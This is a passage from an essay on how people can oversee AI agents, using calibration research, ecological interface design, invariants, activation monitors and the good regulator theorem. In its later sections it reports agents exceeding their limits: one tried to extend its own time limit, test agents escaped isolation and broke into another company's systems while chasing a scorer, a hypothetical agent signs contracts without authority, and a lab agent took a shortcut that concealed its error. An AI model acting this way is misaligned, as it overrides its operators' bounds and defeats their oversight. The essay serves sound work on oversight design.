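The invented shop's agent was overconfident, and evidence suggests that real models often are too. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that the large neural networks of the time tended to be more confident than their accuracy justified. A simple adjustment, fitted on examples the network hadn't trained on, corrected much of this overconfidence.

Early evidence on language models was better. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were in a suitable format. The models were less reliable at predicting whether they would know the answer to an unfamiliar type of question. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam-style questions after its first stage of training, when it had only learned to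 predict text. The further training that turned it into a usable assistant made its calibration worse. Organisations that rent a model normally get this later version.

These studies mostly measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers. That works for a multiple-choice question, but a refund decision has no list of options, and the probability a model assigns to a sentence isn't the probability that the sentence is true. The shop could ask the agent to state its confidence instead, but Miao Xiong and colleagues examined this approach in a 2024 paper and found that language models tended to be overconfident.

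All of these results come from testing models that developers have since replaced, on questions with known answers. They give the shop good reason to audit its own agent, but the shop could not put any of their figures on the display.

Even an accurate probability may be the wrong thing to show. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code with some parts highlighted. Highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the parts a programmer was likely to have to edit, which is information about the work rather than the model, made people faster and their edits better targeted.

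Calibration doesn't separate good proposals from bad ones either. If the agent had given all 100 refunds a confidence of 74 per cent, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but staff could not have used the scores to tell which 26 to stop.

### Objections to ecological displays

Ecological displays were criticised long before anyone proposed using them for language models. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) discuss usability concerns and misconceptions that had built up over 25 years, some of them from their own projects. In general, they argue that designers should care less about the label "ecological" and more about whether a display supports "productive thinking" about a problem. They expect the label to become redundant as that aim spreads.

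Ecological displays have no particular look. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a blog post by one of the people who developed the approach, says that designers keep asking this question and that it has no answer. The post describes the approach as a way of exploring a work domain to find a helpful representation, and shows four resulting displays with no common form. This argument is persuasive, and it explains what was missing from the agent's checklist. Ticks and crosses can be part of an ecological display, but only if an analyst has worked out which facts constrain the answer and where to measure them.

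The approach is hard to test because a defender can always blame a display's failure on poor analysis. *Ecological Interface Design* (2000) assumes that showing the constraints of a workspace explicitly will greatly improve performance. Seppelt and Lee's results with drivers support this assumption, but the controllers in MAHALO responded to advice much the same with or without the diagram.

Another worry is that a constantly moving picture takes people's eyes off the road, so a rival school of design shows information only when automation fails and needs attention. Seppelt and Lee reply that drivers who see the shape in ordinary traffic learn how the system behaves and can then recognise trouble before any alarm. Their results support this for a driver following one car, but someone responsible for 1,000 refunds a week can't watch each payment. A shop would therefore need both approaches.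 Staff could study the whole picture from time to time, and the software could alert them to any point above the curve.

New displays can also add to people's work. Van Paassen and colleagues note that because aviation instruments and training are so standardised, a new display must at first sit alongside the old ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put their checklist next to the full trace, and participants found the result hard to learn and still overwhelming. Part of this added work is unavoidable, because a display that left out the complications of the work would mislead people. But people have limited attention, so designers who add a display ought to show what it is worth taking attention away from.

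For opaque AI, the most important objection to ecological displays is that a clear picture makes even poor data look reliable. Seppelt and Lee's display is a good answer, since its colour faded as the evidence behind it weakened. A refund display could similarly draw a point faintly if staff had audited only five claims of that kind, and leave it off if they had audited none.

### What overseers asked for

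Most of these displays began with a designer's idea of what people needed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) started with the overseers instead. They ran four workshops with small groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who first oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

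Many people tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for undeserved points by working out what the AI was good and bad at, focused on borderline cases, or chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The last strategy probably directs attention to the answers least likely to need checking.

In a second session, the groups designed interfaces on paper. Their wishes fell under four headings:

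- a clear understanding of their role, tasks and responsibilities
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches a decision
- a way to contribute something meaningful
- contact with other overseers and with the AI

A map of the AI's error rates would meet part of the second request, and would mislead less than an explanation written by the model. The first and last requests depend on how an organisation arranges the job, so no display of limits can meet them. Faas and colleagues combined the requests with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations. They argue that an overseer who is bored or feels useless will stop looking carefully, whatever is on the screen. If so, the interface tools that Article 14 requires won't be enough to keep overseers alert.

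Faas and colleagues collected wishes without testing whether the resulting designs helped people catch more grading errors, and the nuclear simulator experiments showed that what people ask for isn't always what helps them. But there is a separate reason to pay attention to borderline cases. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the AI is sometimes a point or two out. A one-point error at 70 changes nothing important, but at 49 it fails a student who should have passed. A display that plotted every mark on a line, with the pass mark drawn across it, would direct the 20 minutes to the few tests near the pass mark. It would not draw attention to a test that the AI marked 30 but that deserved 60, because 30 is far from the pass mark.

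## Failures nobody anticipated, and agents that leave the modelled environment

A line drawn at the pass mark helps with expected errors near that mark. Work domain analysis is also meant to help with faults that nobody foresaw. It does this through invariants such as the water balance, which reveals a leak that nobody had listed. To do the same for a learned model, an analyst has to find a relation that holds while the model works properly and breaks when it doesn't, and that the overseer can check without relying on anything the model reports.

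### Asking again in other words

A refund claim deserves the same decision however the customer phrases it, which gives the shop a relation to test:

decision on the claim = decision on the reworded claim.

Staff can check this without knowing the right decision, because if the two decisions differ, at least one is wrong. The hierarchy of refund work also helps the analyst choose what to vary. Only the grounds, the amount and the records bear on a refund, so the customer's spelling and tone should make no difference.

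Unlike the water balance, this relation can hold during a fault. Suppose the agent decides 100 claims. On 12 it is in effect tossing a coin, and it gets 6 of those wrong. On 4 others it is always wrong because it misreads the policy on sale items. If staff resubmit every claim in new words, about 6 of the 12 random decisions change, and 3 of those were wrong the first time. With five wordings of each claim, the check catches nearly all 6 random errors. It never catches the 4 policy errors, because the agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

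Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, followed a computational biology laboratory that sets AI agents ordinary research tasks and judges the results. The team tests whether an agent succeeds across different phrasings of a task and, separately, whether it succeeds repeatedly with the same phrasing. The repetition test is hard to pass, because an agent that succeeds 8 times in 10, with independent runs, succeeds five times in a row only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). The laboratory uses these tests to decide how far to trust an agent, but passing them is weak evidence that the agent will avoid kinds of failure that the test tasks never provoked.

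### Alarms inside the network

An activation monitor is a small program that reads a network's internal numbers, or activations, as it runs and raises an alarm when they look wrong. If engineers train the monitor on examples of past misbehaviour, there is little reason to expect it to recognise new kinds. They can instead train it on normal activations and have it flag anything else. This is closer to what Rasmussen wanted, but it detects what is unusual rather than what is wrong. A claim written in Welsh might set off the alarm even though the agent handled it correctly, while the errors the agent makes every day on sale items would look normal.

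Such a monitor could still be useful. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 refunds a week were unjustified but within the limit. If a monitor flagged half of those 40 and 5 per cent of the 960 sound ones, staff would review 68 refunds, of which 20 would be unjustified. In a random sample of 68, they would expect to find about 3. These detection rates are invented, and a shop would have to measure its own.

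The monitor gives a reason for suspicion, whereas a failed water balance proves that something is broken. Nobody has yet found a relation between a language model's activations that is as strong as the water balance.

### Balances and walking flies

In the agent's environment, such relations do exist. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, call an agent's work verifiable when people can check success, compliance and important side effects by evidence from outside the model's own narrative. A bank statement is evidence of that kind. Suppose the shop starts the week with £50,000, takes £12,000 and records £9,000 in payments. It should end with

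50,000 + 12,000 − 9,000 = £53,000.

The bank reports £52,400, so £600 has left by a route that nobody recorded. The agent may have used a tool that everyone had forgotten, or a clerk may have made a mistake. The balance check fails either way, so staff can detect the loss without having imagined the route. Unlike the limit on each order, this check covers every way of taking money out of the account.

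That coverage exists because money, like water, can't be in two places at once. Information can be copied, so if the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the shop still has the address and no total comes up short. Much of the harm people fear from agents is of this kind, which is probably the most serious limit on carrying invariants over from process plants.

Other regularities can serve the same purpose as a balance. One of the laboratory's tasks is to label whether a fruit fly's leg is planted or swinging at each moment. Ryo, the lead researcher, plots the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. These legs alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposite phase, he can tell without any theory of the agent that something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong.

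He also described an error that the plot would not reveal. The agent may use two programming languages, one of which numbers the first frame of a video 0 and the other 1. If it doesn't account for this when passing data between them, it shifts every label by one frame, but the legs still alternate and the plot still looks plausible.

In another task, the agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used one fly to represent the rest, and its result still fell within the accepted range. If the speeds were 8, 10 and 12, for example, an agent that copied the middle fly three times would get the correct average of 10. Ryo's team called the real result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and found the shortcut only by going through what the agent had done. A check on the spread of speeds would have caught the error in the example, because three identical flies have no spread.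 But someone would have had to think of that check beforehand, and invariants were meant to spare people from having to anticipate each fault.

### Enough responses to go round

Noticing a fault is half of the job. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication, stated a limit on the other half in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety says that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. More exactly, if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

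number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

A controller with 3 possible responses to 12 kinds of fault can at best limit the outcomes to 4. It would need 12 responses to get the same good outcome every time.

Because of the condition about different outcomes, an overseer with only an "approve" button and a "stop" button can sometimes deal with any number of faults. Blocking a payment has the same result whatever was wrong with it, so that one response is enough if the shop only wants to avoid paying wrongly. But the shop also wants customers to get what they are owed, and for that the clerk needs to correct amounts, ask for evidence and call the carrier. A stop button gives the clerk enough variety to prevent wrong payments, but not to do the rest of the work, and it has no effect after the money has gone.

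Gaube and colleagues divide the responses among three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct or halt single outputs. Those in the systemic layer watch many cases and retrain or redesign the system, or change the task and the organisation around it. Compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Together they have a good range of responses, but retraining is too slow for an unforeseen fault that needs an immediate response. An organisation can also reduce the number of possible faults. Removing a tool the agent doesn't need prevents every fault that would involve it, including those nobody had thought of.

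### What the good regulator theorem proves

People sometimes go further and claim that an overseer can't control an agent without a model of it. They can cite a theorem from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Principia Cybernetica Web calls the theorem the *Law of Regulatory Models* and presents it as a stronger version of requisite variety.

In their set-up, a system is in some state *s*, a regulator responds with *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Suppose a clerk handles refund proposals and, for simplicity, every proposal within the balance is justified.

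| Proposal | Clerk pays | Clerk blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the balance | Right | Wrong |
| Above the balance | Wrong | Right |

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*).

If a clerk is right three times in four, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.81 bits, and if the clerk is always right, it is 0, the minimum. By the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimises this entropy chooses its response by a fixed function of the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*). Here *h* gives "pay" for proposals within the balance and "block" for those above it.

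To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other would make the outcome frequencies more unequal, which would lower their entropy. But an optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy, so all the responses it uses in any one state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore always use just one of them without changing the outcomes, which makes its response a function of the state.

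Conant and Ashby call that function a model. The title of their paper overstates their result, as they partly admit. A clerk who chooses at random whether to block each excessive refund by email or telephone succeeds just as well without following a fixed function. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex", so "every" in the title covers only the simplest good regulators.

The word "model" has drawn harsher criticism. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2021) called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. The theorem's "model" is only a function of the system's state, and that function can be constant. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest good regulator holds the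 putter at any fixed angle, say 63 degrees, and it would be odd to call that a model of where the hole is.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either. A clerk who blocks every sound refund and pays every excessive one also scores 0, because the outcome is always "wrong". A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that can't reliably keep them clean can still count as good by reliably leaving them dirty. Others replied that "good" here only meant "steady", and that most goals can be expressed in terms of entropy by choosing a suitable outcome variable. That answers the mathematical objection, but anyone applying the theorem to oversight has to choose that variable explicitly.

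### Newer versions, and the doorstop

The post by johnswentworth also repairs the theorem. In his version, the regulator receives some information and must store what it will need before learning which of many tasks it faces. Suppose that any difference in what the information implies about the system would change the best action in at least one task. Then a regulator that performs optimally and stores nothing superfluous must store exactly what the information reveals about the system, which deserves to be called a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to systems whose outcomes depend partly on chance.

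Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, took another route. They write *x* for the state of the regulator and *y* for the state of its environment, and let an observer decide which combinations count as good. The regulator is good if there is a non-empty set *R* of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside it. An observer can then treat each state *x* as a belief about the environment, namely that it is in one of the states

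ψ(*x*) = { *y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R* }.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new input, much as a careful person's would. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so the "belief" an observer can attach to it never changes. The same construction gives nontrivial beliefs for a detective working through clues. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must always begin by building a model.

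The shop's payment software falls between the doorstop and the detective. For the order of lamps, it stores one number, the £30 still refundable, which an observer can interpret as a belief that the customer has had £50 back. After a £20 refund, it stores £10, which corresponds to a belief that the customer has had £70 back. Like the doorstop, the software has no beliefs about the agent's reasons, but it still keeps total refunds within £80.

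None of these theorems shows that an overseer must model the agent. The 1970 version requires only that the response depend on the state in a fixed way, and the clerk's rule about balances meets that requirement. Virgo and colleagues' version allows a trivial model. The repaired version is the most useful because it gives a test, which is whether a difference in the agent would change the overseer's best action. No difference in the agent would change the best action on a refund above the balance. For a doubtful claim about a broken lamp, this agent's tendency to believe photographs might matter a good deal.

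A better argument for modelling the agent is that it could warn the overseer earlier. Conant and Ashby compare a cow that warms itself after its blood has cooled with one whose skin senses the cold air first, and they consider waiting for the error the inferior method. An overseer who relies on the bank balance learns about the £600 after it has gone. Early warning hardly matters where software can hold an action until somebody has checked it, but it would be very useful where an action can't be held or undone. The environment alone may not reveal what the agent is about to do.

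### Off the map

All of these checks also assume that the agent acts only within the environment the analyst modelled. Suppose the refund agent can browse the web and can't open a tracking record, so it registers for an account on the carrier's site and accepts the terms in the shop's name. The hierarchy has entries for orders, payments and messages but none for signing contracts, and every balance still holds. Virgo and colleagues' proof has the same limit, since the system is guaranteed to stay within a set of states only in the environment that the observer wrote down.

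Sometimes an agent tries to change a limit set on it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments automatically. The researchers had set a time limit in code that the system could edit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend it instead of making the experiments run faster.

The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the apparent motive was mainly to understand how the test's scoring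 software worked. That finding is based on six days' work by three people at OpenAI's offices. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

If METR is right, an analyst could have foreseen part of this. The scorer belonged to the test environment, and an agent that pursues a high score has a reason to take an interest in whatever produces it, just as the refund agent had a reason to pay out £24. But the analyst is unlikely to have included another company's computers in a description of the environment. Such a description can suggest what an agent will be drawn to, but not how far it will go to reach it.

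### Fences, revisions and smaller jobs

The obvious response is to enforce the boundary by technical means. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes plans for network and access protections, confined execution, regular automated security testing, and better monitoring and alerts. An enforced boundary also provides an invariant as good as any in a process plant. An environment that is meant to be sealed should have zero connections to the outside, and any other number is a fault, whatever the agent was doing. The count has to come from equipment that the agent can't reach.

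OpenAI's test environment already had controls meant to isolate the agents. How well such controls work depends on the agent they contain, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model running with reduced safeguards. An overseer therefore needs someone to have measured what the agent can break, even if nobody knows how it works. OpenAI doesn't appear to think isolation is enough either. Its plan includes monitoring the models' chain of thought and changing how it trains them, and according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the incident, the company concluded that alignment failed as much as security did.

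Another reply is to widen the model after each incident. Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer is meant for this, but the process is slow. If an agent has 20 ways out that nobody has listed, each with a 5 per cent chance that the agent uses it in a given year, the organisation should expect one incident a year. If it closes one route after each incident, it should still expect 0.75 a year after five incidents, assuming nobody has meanwhile given the agent new tools or a stronger model.

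One way to learn faster is to treat near misses as incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs before the break-in. Another way is to revise the hierarchy at a higher level than the one where the trouble appeared. After the incident involving the carrier's account, the shop could ban accounts with that carrier. Or it could identify the function the agent had performed, add "entering into agreements" to the hierarchy, and list everything else that would let the agent do it. The second revision covers incidents that haven't happened yet, which the method was meant to help with.

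The remaining reply is to use agents only where somebody can draw the boundary and defend it. Zhu and Cai propose widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence of bounded authority, detectable failures, safe recovery and human control suited to the case. They point out that a laboratory system limited to approved procedures behind interlocks may be more trustworthy than an apparently less consequential agent with free access to networks and passwords. They call this proposal a heuristic, and it comes from a critical reading of the literature, not a trial. It would also rule out many of the jobs people want agents for, such as anything that needs the open web. That restriction seems justified for actions that nobody can reverse, but probably not for booking a restaurant table.

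### What overseers do now

Passi and Singh found that people audit an agent's work afterwards, monitor it as it runs, and steer it beforehand by setting permissions, budgets and instructions. Research and products lean towards auditing, which is laborious and comes too late to prevent anything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to identify which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce a one-line answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read.

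Live monitoring requires the same reading, but against a deadline. The biologists don't attempt it, and instead run the agents on set tasks and go through the results, records and failures afterwards. Ryo's plot of the legs was his own quick check, not a feature of any agent's interface. Steering the agents also involves a trade-off. The team argued over how much method to put into an instruction, since with too little the agent has to guess, and with a lot the team has already done much of the reasoning. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the sparse instruction and used more computation with the full one.

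This example comes from one laboratory, whose staff were evaluating agents and had the time and expertise to find a copied fly. A clerk with 1,000 refunds a week has neither. Passi and Singh observe that the makers of agents favour pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button is little help to somebody who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh want organisations that deploy agents to name the people who may halt a process, revoke its passwords or demand that it run again, and to give them time for the job. They also want those organisations to buy an agent only if they get access to its logs. Without the logs, after a failure that no model of the environment covered, the clerk would depend on the vendor's goodwill to find out where the agent had been.
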